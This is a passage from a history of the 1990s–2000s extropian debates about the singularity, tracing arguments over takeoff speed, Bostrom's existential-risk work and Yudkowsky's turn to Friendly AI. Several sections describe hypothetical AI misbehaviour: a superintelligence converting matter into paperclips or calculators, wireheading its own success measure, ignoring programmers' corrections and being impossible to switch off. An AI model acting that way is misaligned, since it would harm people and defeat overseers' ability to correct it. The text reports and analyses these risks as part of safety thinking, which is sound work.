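Alexander Chislenko, another extropian, distrusted extrapolating growth curves in general. He remembered calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Forecasters had focused first on the population explosion, then on energy consumption, then on expansion into space, and by 1998 on computer memory and speed. At each point, he wrote, people pay most attention to whatever is just about to peak, because its growth looks most exciting then. All of history seems to have been leading up to it, and people forget that they recently felt the same about something else.

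Chislenko's history is a warning about how people choose which curves to extrapolate, but it doesn't show that computing would level off before it mattered. Vinge agreed with the warning but thought computing was a special case, because powerful hardware was plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence, which gave people an objective reason to watch it. Chislenko had already questioned that connection. If people could now model the mind of a small insect, he wrote, a million times more memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects", unless someone also found better ways to design minds.

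Anders Sandberg gave a different reason to expect gradual change. He thought that as knowledge grows, a project needs specialists from more and more fields, so a small group can't get far ahead in all of them. This counted against singularity stories that depend on one small group getting a decisive technology before everyone else. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy. He also expected rivals and early prototypes to exist well before any finished superintelligence. The United States built nuclear weapons first but could not stop others from developing them.

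### Vinge's answer

Vinge began his reply by reducing his claim to two points. He argued that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Although neither point was about speed, Vinge still expected a very fast transition. He now described the speed as a plausible side effect, and supported it using the same comparison to evolution he had made in 1993.

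No one directly answered More's argument about slow institutions, but Vinge's replies to other people suggest a partial answer. He told the writer Gregory Benford that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and no longer depend much on those who stayed behind. He told Sandberg that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, however much they had invested in the old ones. He offered this second claim as an intuition, without examples. If it is right, More's example of office computers is a poor guide, because those machines were useful only once people had reorganised their work around them.

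Vinge was more specific about how he might be wrong. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that machines would never reach even human intelligence. He thought the likeliest explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", his name for a rule under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. If hardware became a thousand times better and then a thousand times better again, the second gain would improve software no more than the first. Every attempt at a larger and more complex system would end in another expensive failure. Vinge didn't claim that the rule was true, but he would bet on it if programmers kept to conventional engineering. He saw two signs that a singularity was probably on its way: the most powerful systems coming to look more like animals than engineered products, and lasting unemployment caused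 by technology. He did agree with More that a slow transition would be much safer, and he hoped for one.

### The argument on the list

When the open discussion began, Hanson tried to identify what remained in dispute. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that within a billion years their descendants might build superhuman minds and a world hard to imagine. Vinge was saying that much the same would happen within a few years of the first such minds, and that those minds were only decades away. Hanson took the comparison with evolution to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

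Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might have been too small a part of the world's thinking to matter yet. He suggested comparing all the computing power on the planet with all the brainpower. If current trends held, machines would make up most of the total within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, and their total power grew to thousands and then millions of times that of humanity, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. This is a good answer to Hanson's second problem, since doubling computing power would have little effect until computers did a large share of the world's thinking.

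Hanson accepted the reasoning for the sake of argument and calculated that if computing power drove the economy and kept growing at its present rate, the economy might double every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. The economy would still grow about 32-fold in a decade, without any break in the curve. Finney also suggested that laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could absorb them, so growth rates would leave out much of what was happening. Hanson answered that this had long been true, and that growth had long been limited by how fast people could absorb change.

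In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied to More, calling his doubt about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised. His answer depended on what he called a seed AI, a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code. Its intelligence depends on its computing power and how efficiently it uses that power. As it becomes more intelligent, it can improve its efficiency, which makes it more intelligent again. The program gets stuck while each gain produces a smaller one, but takes off once each gain produces another at least as large. Yudkowsky therefore expected a bottleneck followed by "a sharp snap upwards", which would begin below human level and pass it rapidly.

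In his example, the first crude version needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once it learns to run as efficiently as a brain, its old intelligence takes up only 1 percent of the machine, and it can use the rest to become much more capable. If instead the first version needs only a tenth of a brain's power and has no more available, it could stay near human level for years, though he thought ten at most. He also granted that every kind of mind might get stuck at the human level, since nearly all humans are at about the same level. But he thought this was weak evidence, because a brain doesn't redesign itself.

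Hanson asked what these conclusions were based on, if not on comparison with other cases in which intelligence had grown. In the cases he knew, the easy wins came early, big wins were rare, and most growth came from many small improvements spread across a whole society. He questioned why one isolated machine should find a long run of easy big wins in its own design. Hanson later quoted Yudkowsky's reply: "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work." Yudkowsky saw the history of AI as a few big wins among many useless failures. Hanson answered, as Yudkowsky quoted him, that if half a dozen insights had produced most of the progress, they would fit on one short page. Anyone who understood that page would then be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else, which Hanson said was very far from the case.

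On 18 September Hanson turned to the passage in *Staring into the Singularity* where computer speeds go to infinity, which he called the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen. He argued that if more minds made hardware improve faster, the tripling of the world's population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time of computers, and it hadn't. He added that nobody would expect twice as many chip designers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that the passage was only an illustration, a defence he would repeat in 2001. Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and saw no reason why this feedback should become explosive rather than exponential.

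Yudkowsky's final reason was his confidence in his own ability. Given as much computing power as a human brain and something like a Manhattan Project, he believed that he could build a mind with superhuman scientific and technological abilities within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Nobody else could check this, because the machine didn't exist. Hanson had real cases to support his view, but none of them included a mind that could read and edit its own workings. They are a reason to start out doubtful about a sudden jump, but they can't rule one out. The two kept arguing by email. In October, Yudkowsky (1998) was still telling Hanson, in *AI big wins*, that any given AI would either reach its full potential within hours or stall for centuries.

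### Why Hanson gave up

Hanson explained that he had centered the debate on Vinge's concept "exactly to avoid this elephant that becomes all things to all people." He hoped Vinge would defend the concept in detail. Failing that, he would settle for general agreement that Vinge had not supported it with a coherent analysis.

Yudkowsky thought Vinge's idea was right but too abstract to test, and that debaters therefore had to supply their own specific models. When Hanson objected that these models weren't Vinge's, Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy and that a coherent analysis from someone else should count too.

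On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge ranked what might happen. A "very hard takeoff" in networks of many small processors came first. No singularity at all came second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. The enhancement of human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", in which society and its machines merge into something like one organism, probably through a very gentle takeoff. Ranking the two extremes above the gentler outcomes makes sense if software is the obstacle, since progress would be very fast if people got past it and would stall if they didn't. Vinge gave no argument for the order, though, and called betting on this "really foolish".

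"O.K. Uncle," Hanson wrote the same day. He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to hold people's attention, but now concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. As Hanson now saw it, Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept, and Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them. This is a little unfair to Vinge, who had given a reason for the speed, though only an analogy, and had described signs that would count against his view.

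The next day Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky named Moravec and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler as allies. Hanson asked why, if so many people agreed, he could find no published analysis that made the case. He also asked Yudkowsky to put numbers on "rapidly" and "short time", and suggested income as a measure of intelligence, since a thinker who solves real problems can charge for it. Yudkowsky had said that he neither knew nor cared about world economic growth. He summed up the two weeks in a parody of the King James Bible, in which the singularity appears to a mathematician, an economist, a nanotechnologist and others, who each understand it in terms of their own field and are "still debating" at the end.

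### More and Kurzweil

By 2002 More was willing to call his surge a singularity, as he did in an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil first published on KurzweilAI.net on 26 February that year. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) discusses three meanings of the word that More had set out. A singularity could be a wall beyond which nobody can predict anything, a runaway of AI that leaves humans behind, or a historically brief surge that carries people in stages from the human condition to something beyond it. More expected the surge, and thought some people would be further along than others at any given time.

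Kurzweil had described the singularity a year earlier, in *The Singularity* (2001), as a merger of human and machine intelligence. He based his forecast on "accelerating returns", the idea that each stage of technology supplies better tools for creating the next. In his simplest model, the computing power that a dollar buys is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. He then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the doubling time shrink. His data seemed to fit this shrinking doubling time. By his estimate, computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002.

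To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil first estimated the computing power of a human brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He predicted that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power around 2023, and the computing power of ten billion brains around 2049. As for the software, he expected researchers to work out how the human brain operates by 2029.

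Even this growth is a surge rather than a wall, because the curve never reaches infinity. Moravec had objected in 1999 that Kurzweil was too cautious. He argued that inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, if a better algorithm, chip layout and circuit each double a computer's speed, together they make it eight times faster. Computing power should therefore rise more than in proportion to knowledge. If it rises with the square of knowledge, each doubling of knowledge takes half as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil concluded that whether growth is a surge or a wall depends on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

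Both men assumed that a given amount of computing power produces knowledge at the same rate, however much people already know. Hanson had disputed this in 1998. If each discovery is harder than the last, knowledge grows more slowly than computing power, and even ordinary exponential growth is no longer guaranteed.

More found the trends compelling but expected people to slow them down. He advised businesses on change, and had seen projects with good software fail because managers hadn't changed how employees worked or what the company paid them for. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had taken decades to have widespread effects. Programming tools were also improving slowly, and the slower parts of the process would hold back the faster ones. He had no formula for these delays, and guessed that they might add two years or twenty.

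Kurzweil replied that people were adopting each new technology faster than the last. He said that some farmers still ploughed with oxen, and that this had not appreciably slowed Intel. But Intel doesn't depend on those farmers, while a company can't benefit from new software until its own staff change. Kurzweil's own figures partly support More. He estimated that the productivity of programmers doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. If better machines depend on both, programming will increasingly limit the rate of progress, as one of Hanson's bottlenecks would.

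All this made surprisingly little difference to the dates they predicted. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and the singularity around 2045. Max More thought it would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He pointed out that even modest differences in timing could matter to someone deciding whether to save for old age or spend nearly everything before progress accelerated.

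Max More worried most about people who would simply wait, whom he called "Passive Singularitarians". He said he already saw a distressing number of people who hoped to live for centuries but apparently neither exercised nor ate well, trusting medicine to cure ageing before they died. He thought the danger was greatest when people imagined the singularity happening at a particular moment, as the inevitable result of other people's work. Kurzweil also disliked passivity, but he held that halting technological progress was essentially impossible, and that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the trends.

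Yudkowsky, who expected a far more abrupt change, made a similar complaint. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that Kurzweil thought his curves were inevitable and left no room for anyone to influence the outcome. He recalled asking Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. By his account, Kurzweil replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. To Yudkowsky, that was ordinary technological progress under the name of a singularity. He overstated the charge of fatalism, since Kurzweil had told More that technology could go badly wrong and that people needed to strive to preserve human values. But Yudkowsky wanted Kurzweil to do more than agree that the singularity was coming, such as urging students into the relevant professions or putting some money into research on modelling the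 brain.

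## Those who turned the prediction into a safety problem

Yudkowsky wanted Kurzweil to influence the singularity as well as predict it. Deliberately improving an outcome requires knowing something about how present choices affect it, but Vinge had described the singularity as a wall that hid everything beyond it. People who wanted to make the singularity safe therefore first had to show that they could predict at least part of what would follow it.

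### Is anything knowable beyond the singularity?

Bostrom objected in 1998 that if the outcome of a singularity were totally unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to influence it. Very little knowledge would be enough to give people a reason. If designing an AI carefully raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent, and everyone's life is at stake, the effort is well worth it.

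Bostrom thought people could know much more than that, because a superintelligence would reshape the world to suit the values its makers gave it. He expected those values to come from a fairly small set, the ones common among the most influential people at the time. Each value has an "attractor", a state of the world containing as much as possible of the thing valued. Once events started moving towards an attractor, they would continue until they reached it. He called this the track hypothesis.

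Someone could therefore know that a superintelligence will maximise pleasure without knowing which arrangement of matter would do that or what the pleasure would feel like. Bostrom accepted that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, but he denied that this would stop us from predicting much of what they did. The track hypothesis does depend on one set of values winning. If several superintelligences competed, he thought economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour, but the result might be a compromise that none of their makers had chosen.

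Hanson questioned the comparison with goldfish. He thought goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can and already know a good deal about minds in general. He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a wall.

Hal Finney defended a more modest kind of prediction. He wrote that insects understand nothing, so the fair question is whether their built-in responses work on humans at the level of detail that matters to insects. These responses often work. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, who might try to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. People might likewise predict simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. However, butterflies evolved their responses to large animals over many generations, as those that responded badly died. People would be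 meeting a superintelligence for the first time, and might not survive a wrong guess.

The quantum theorist Michael Nielsen looked for things no intelligence could do. Special relativity almost certainly rules out signals faster than light. In 1982 two groups used facts physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Computer scientists had also proved that one problem, Succinct Circuit Value, has no efficient solution even on a quantum computer, so in practice a superintelligence could not solve even modestly large cases of it.

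Nielsen conceded that such limits were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics or society. The limits also offer little protection, since a machine that cannot exceed the speed of light could still kill everyone. Nielsen doubted that superintelligent machines would take over, because they might want a niche that people do not occupy. He compared humans and bacteria, either of which could be called the dominant species. But people kill bacteria in enormous numbers, without hostility, whenever bacteria get in their way.

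Vinge said during the debate that he liked speculating about the posthuman world. Yudkowsky, by contrast, listed the main questions about the singularity in his 1998 comment and answered the one about what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

### Bostrom on accidents

In 1998 Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have unintended values only if its makers made a serious mistake, and he said little about how that might happen. Over the next five years such mistakes became one of his main subjects.

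In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He listed sudden disasters roughly from what he thought most likely to least likely. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

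This example is more worrying than his park benches, which he had found implausible because nobody would want to build a machine with that aim. Plenty of people want answers to mathematical problems. The disaster happens because the makers give the machine a final goal that they wanted only as a means to other things.

Bostrom also argued that people could not handle such risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. They have to foresee the danger and act before it happens. These risks are also hard to estimate, because there are no past cases to count. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, but he presented this as a subjective opinion.

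*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contains his better-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. He also argued that such a machine, like the park-bench builder, would keep its goals because it would judge any change to them by the goals it already had, so its initial goals matter enormously. A friend would not want to become someone who would hurt you, and in the same way a truly friendly machine would not choose to become unfriendly. This argument covers only deliberate changes, and a machine that rewrites itself might still damage its goals by accident.

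Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, but with great care. His reason was the order in which the dangers would arrive. Suppose advanced nanotechnology has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, and superintelligence a 30 percent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is

1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44 percent.

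If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect people from nanotechnology, so the total risk is only 30 percent. But this assumes that hurrying doesn't make superintelligence more dangerous. If skipping safety work to finish first raises the total risk to 50 percent, people would do better to let nanotechnology come first.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, a recent article about a debate among veterans of the Extropians list, describes Yudkowsky as a former AI evangelist who "changed his mind very radically". Yudkowsky told the story himself in a series of autobiographical blog posts in September 2008. The collected version, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, presents them as an illustration of "the dynamics of irrational belief". In one post, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky 2008), he admitted that he could not stand to reread his old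 writing and wasn't sure in what order or in which year things had happened. Many of his messages from those years survive, and they differ from his 2008 account in some places.

Yudkowsky at first strongly distrusted warnings about technology. In *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky 2008), he recalled reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at the age of nine and learning from it to see history as a struggle between scientists and the people who had opposed vaccines, anaesthetics and steam engines. When someone said that a technology had risks as well as benefits, he assumed that they wanted either easy applause or a way to regulate it out of existence. He did accept some dangers. In a March 1999 message that a subscriber called den Otter quoted, he gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival. But the threat he described was a war fought with nanotechnology, and he looked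 to superintelligence for rescue.

A year later the two men argued about AI itself, in a thread that began with *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky 2000). Den Otter feared that any superintelligence would seek its own survival and might exterminate people to secure it. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI's motives were "a coinflip" and that it might wipe humanity out. He thought nobody could force a sufficiently advanced mind to do anything, even by writing its source code, and that nobody knew whether such a mind would acquire its own motives or run on "momentum", keeping the goals it started with.

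He still believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind could see which moral decisions were objectively correct. But in case it found no such morality, he planned to give it "suggestions" that described the happiest future for humanity he could devise. A superintelligence he called the Sysop would then protect people and stop other minds from harming one another. Den Otter pointed out that a simple glitch could be as deadly as a change of heart, and asked who would monitor the Sysop.

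Yudkowsky's replies show that he was still far from treating safety as an engineering problem. He had considered giving the programmers an override but rejected it, because he thought planning one would cause anxiety that outweighed the danger of having none. He had also considered an AI that would pause before it was intelligent enough to discover objective morality, giving people a couple of thousand subjective millennia to enjoy themselves first. He expected the AI to reject this plan because it would be unsure whether pausing was right and would upgrade itself a little further to find out. This reasoning assumes that the AI wants to do what is right. An AI that only pursued the goals its programmers gave it would pause if pausing was one of those goals.

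### A fallback plan

*That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes how Yudkowsky first came to think the fallback was necessary. In 2000 he still thought that the possibility of a meaningless life had no effect on any decision, so everyone had the same interest in superintelligence. Then he noticed that some people would prefer not to die even if life was meaningless. They would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish, and the resulting conflict could prevent a good outcome if life did have a meaning.

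Den Otter was such a person, though Yudkowsky does not mention him in his account. He mentions Brian Atkins, who was funding the new Singularity Institute and presumably wanted to survive. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to fund something he might regret. But the institute was founded in July 2000, and Yudkowsky had offered den Otter his "suggestions" in March, so he probably had the idea of a fallback before he felt an obligation to Atkins.

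He later thought his reasons for taking up the question had mattered much less than the work it led to. As long as he expected a superintelligence to discover what was right, he never had to say what "right" meant. To write a fallback, he had to describe a morality precisely enough to program it, and the more he tried, the less mysterious morality seemed.

By 6 November 2000, Yudkowsky had gone further than the memoir suggests. He told another subscriber that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about making AI friendly, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. He had "since gotten over this" and now tried to describe the whole problem in terms of cause and effect. Yet in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (Yudkowsky 2008), he recalled that in 2001 he had still not admitted that his earlier self was wrong in any important way. One reader of the memoir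 also remembered the change happening about a year earlier than Yudkowsky did, and recalled feeling intense relief when Yudkowsky's long paper on the subject appeared.

On 18 April 2001, Yudkowsky announced the first public version of his paper "Friendly AI" (*"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, 2001). He had started it the previous September as a small addition to his guide to coding an AI, but it had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the guide. He soon retitled it *Creating Friendly AI*.

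Yudkowsky argues through much of the paper that we should not expect an AI to behave like a person. Humans resent being controlled and take revenge because evolution gave them those tendencies, and an AI would have them only if someone built them in. An AI would not develop human kindness by itself either. Yudkowsky was therefore less concerned about rebellion than about mistakes. In a "subgoal stomp", for instance, a goal the AI adopted only as a means to another goal displaces that other goal. In "wireheading", the AI tampers with its own measure of success, so that it registers success without achieving anything.

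Yudkowsky's main remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its own goals. Suppose programmers tell an AI to make people happy, and later add that drugging them doesn't count. If the AI's final goal is happiness as first described, the correction looks like an obstacle, because it rules out an easy way to succeed. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat the first instruction as evidence about what the programmers were trying to describe. The correction is then further evidence, so the AI has a reason to accept it. He called this "external reference semantics". It lets programmers fix many individual errors, but they still have to get right, at the start, how the AI decides what counts as evidence about its goals. If that part is wrong, the AI may ignore their corrections.

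His plans changed less than his theory. The announcement's table of contents puts minus signs beside regulation and giving up the technology, and a plus sign beside selective support for projects. It also includes the conclusion that "Evolution is not safe" for developing an AI's goals. This matches his later account. He dropped his scheme for an open-source project built on self-modifying rules of thumb, but repeated his old arguments against banning technology and still intended to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

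He came to think that the fallback had both helped him and slowed him down. It let him admit a 10 percent chance that his moral theory was wrong, then 20 percent, without feeling that everything depended on the theory being right. But no single step was large enough to make him reconsider the plans he had built on the theory, so each time he adjusted the justification and kept the plans.

### The argument that ended the old view

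Yudkowsky dated the decisive change to 2002. He had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites, since selection is blind and intelligence can look ahead. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether Yudkowsky's AI designs stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people probably could not build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand it while building it.

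Yudkowsky changed his mind while working on a science-fiction story about a physical effect that made certain outcomes happen. If the effect guaranteed outcome C, it also guaranteed whatever earlier event B was needed for C, and whatever A was needed for B. The effect did not think or evolve, but it directed events towards a result, as natural selection and intelligence do. From these three cases he formed the general idea of an "optimization process", which limits the future to a small part of what is possible.

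The idea undermined his old view because it let him describe a powerful mind without words such as "goal" or "wants", which can lead people to imagine a machine wondering whether its goal is worthwhile. A machine can consist of a model that predicts the results of possible actions, a rule that scores those results, and a mechanism that carries out the highest-scoring action. Nothing in such a machine checks whether the scoring rule is a good one, and a different rule would direct the same machinery toward different results. He concluded that his 1997 design would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. A machine told to prepare for a purpose it would discover later would keep making such tools if it never found one.

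Bostrom had made the same point with his park benches in 1998, four years before Yudkowsky accepted it in this form. In a December 2004 message, Yudkowsky suggested why he had been so slow. His parents and others had told him repeatedly that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it had prepared him to make the opposite mistake about machines.

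In the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader named Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process, and that nobody had shown that minds become optimizers as they modify themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not good examples of optimizers. The objection matters for predicting how a particular AI will behave. But even if Roko was right, Yudkowsky's earlier view that every sufficiently intelligent mind would become ethical is still wrong, because a single possible design that stays indifferent is enough to refute it.

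In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008), Yudkowsky recalled that he changed his plans in late 2002, when he decided that he was not ready to write an AI and would not proceed until he knew it was safe. He had always said that he allowed for the risk of a basic mistake, but he had never felt that one could really happen. He had compared his project with its rivals, as though being the most careful would be enough, and he now saw that even the best project could kill everyone.

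According to the surviving messages, he had accepted by March 2000 that AI might wipe people out, had stopped assuming an objective morality by that November, and kept his plan to build quickly for about two more years. He put the whole error at "six damned years". The date when he decided to abandon the plan comes mainly from his memory. On 9 December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, but that too few people would support it and "Moore's Law goes on ticking." One reader noted that it is hard to tell whether he wrote this before or after that decision.

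The AI researcher Shane Legg thought the new policy was risky as well. He expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem without a concrete AI design. Another reader replied that there was no point in being first to a disaster. That is a good answer if the careful group would cause the disaster by hurrying, but it doesn't address the risk that a careless group builds a powerful AI first.

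By 2004 Yudkowsky had reversed his view of what would happen by default. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he called wiping out the human species an easier problem than Friendly AI. He argued that researchers could do it by finding a few techniques that worked, without understanding why, and combining them into a self-improving program. He warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

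### Earlier warnings

In 1959, before Yudkowsky was born, I. J. Good wrote that an explosion of machine intelligence might lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1970 he had realized that people might not be able to switch off a machine that could outwit them, so its motives would matter more than having an off switch. In 1982 he suggested building the superintelligent machine first and then asking it to work out ethics, much as Yudkowsky would propose in the 1990s.

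In 1974, the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people, would not work unless the robot also knew what was good or bad for people in every conceivable situation. Its builders would need almost infinite knowledge to give it that understanding. He thought the only safe robot with a mind of its own would be one built exactly like a human being, and that such a robot would be much less useful.

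The AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave a similar warning in his afterword to a 1984 edition of "True Names", Vinge's story about hackers. He wrote that it is always dangerous to let servants choose how to achieve a goal, because they may misinterpret what their masters want, as in the tales of Faust and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs that pursue goals and make themselves more powerful. About a decade later, reading the collection named after the story persuaded Yudkowsky to try to create such programs as fast as he could.

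Moravec and Vinge had also seen the danger, but Moravec wanted to build the machines quickly anyway, and Vinge expected attempts at control to fail. On the Extropians list, Bostrom and den Otter raised the problem while Yudkowsky was still arguing against either imposing goals on machines or looking for a fallback. Yudkowsky contributed by working on the problem full time and proposing a detailed design. His external reference semantics was in effect an answer to Versenyi, because the builders would not need to know everything that is good for people if the machine could keep learning it from them.

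## The objection that the singularity is a religious or political story

The extropians noticed early that the singularity resembled a religious idea, and in December 1996 they were arguing about it under the subject line "Singularity-worship". In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Max More wrote that the idea combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and he thought it deserved critical examination for that reason. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book on the subject the year before, called the singularity a "profoundly suspect suggestion". He regretted that the expected dates fell fairly close to those superstitious people had proposed for the end of the world, though both he and More still expected enormous changes.

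### Brin and Sandberg

Another commenter, the science-fiction writer David Brin, placed the singularity in a long tradition of hoping to reach a higher state. For most of history, he wrote, people had sought this through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the last century some had begun to seek it through knowledge and skill, which he called "techno-transcendentalism". Marxists and Freudians had expected their models of society and the mind to make people happier, and eugenicists had wanted to improve the human animal. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had promised nuclear energy too cheap to meter, and later ones colonies in space and, most recently, complete freedom and privacy through encryption. Brin noticed that people with these hopes often had contempt for contemporary society, which could be unkind to bright people.

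Several of these technologies did arrive, including nuclear power and encryption for ordinary people, but none freed people from their everyday troubles. Brin's list is therefore a better reason to doubt that a singularity would end death and poverty than to doubt that machines will outthink people.

Brin himself believed that a singularity was highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept." He reasoned that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that people would have to become much wiser or perish. This is the kind of hopeful reasoning he had just described, because even if those are the only two possibilities, the awfulness of one doesn't make the other more likely.

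Anders Sandberg was more concerned with how the idea affected discussion. In remarks that Broderick quoted, he distinguished three kinds of singularity. In a Transcension, people change into something completely different and unknowable. An Inflexion Point is the moment when accelerating progress begins to slow, as on an S-shaped curve. A Prediction Horizon is a date beyond which people can't foresee or understand much of what happens.

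Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version because it was the most overwhelming. People ended discussions by saying that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as believers call something the will of God. The idea also encouraged people to see the singularity as destiny, which left many feeling helpless.

Some evidence suggests he was right about the discussions. On a 1996 web page, Yudkowsky dismissed talk of life after the singularity as futile. Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyze it, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Peter McCluskey partly blamed the word "singularity", because its mathematical meaning encouraged people with "apocalyptic tendencies" to expect a sudden jump. His suggested replacements included "the transcension", which Sandberg had used for the version he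 found most worrying.

### Hughes on millennial thinking

James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, developed a fuller account of how such stories distort judgement. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) defined millennialism as the expectation that a perfect world will follow the destruction of this one, and that a redeemer will cast down the evil and raise up the righteous. Hughes found the same impulse in medieval French peasants, in Chinese rebels who followed a "Coming Buddha", and in revolutionary socialists and fascists. He argued that it leads people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, and to respond to them fatalistically or in other unsuitable ways. He hoped that people who knew about these biases could separate well-grounded estimates of the risks from the "psycho-cultural baggage" that came with them, and he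 did not conclude that the risks were imaginary.

In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) called the Singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect" of transhumanism. He thought most of them believed that the technology would arrive whatever people did, and that they would be among the lucky few to merge with superintelligence. He considered Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute a "messianic" version of the sect, and its attempt to build a machine that would protect humanity a form of magical thinking.

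The charge of fatalism fits Kurzweil's view of technological progress fairly well, and also the passive believers More had warned about, but not Yudkowsky, who thought the outcome depended on what people did. Whether his project was magical thinking depends on whether anyone could design such a machine, and a comparison with messiahs can't settle that.

Hughes reported that most Singularitarians angrily rejected the comparison. He quoted an online encyclopedia entry, presumably edited by one of them, that listed differences between the singularity and the Rapture, in which many evangelicals expect God to take believers up to heaven. According to the entry, people cause the singularity and can affect its nature, nobody knows whether it will turn out well, and insiders have no special privileges. Some of these differences depend on whose account of the singularity is used. Hans Moravec wrote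 that an entity that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be eaten, and that this might be routine for humans who "dally too long on slow Earth". Hughes read this as damnation for latecomers, although Moravec was describing competition for resources, not punishment.

Some believers welcomed the resemblance to religion that made Broderick suspicious. In 2006 the Mormon Transhumanist Association found a religious reason for hope in the parallels between Mormon teaching and the singularity. The parallels it listed included imminent change, transformed bodies, indefinitely long lives and a role for human work in bringing these about.

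Hughes also thought that apocalyptic beliefs could lead to violence, and was puzzled that Singularitarians who feared a machine apocalypse had done little more than "contribute a couple of dollars" to research. He suggested this was because they had not grown up with guns and rarely lived near like-minded people, but they may also have been less like a millennial sect than he supposed.

### Carrico and the charge of a cult

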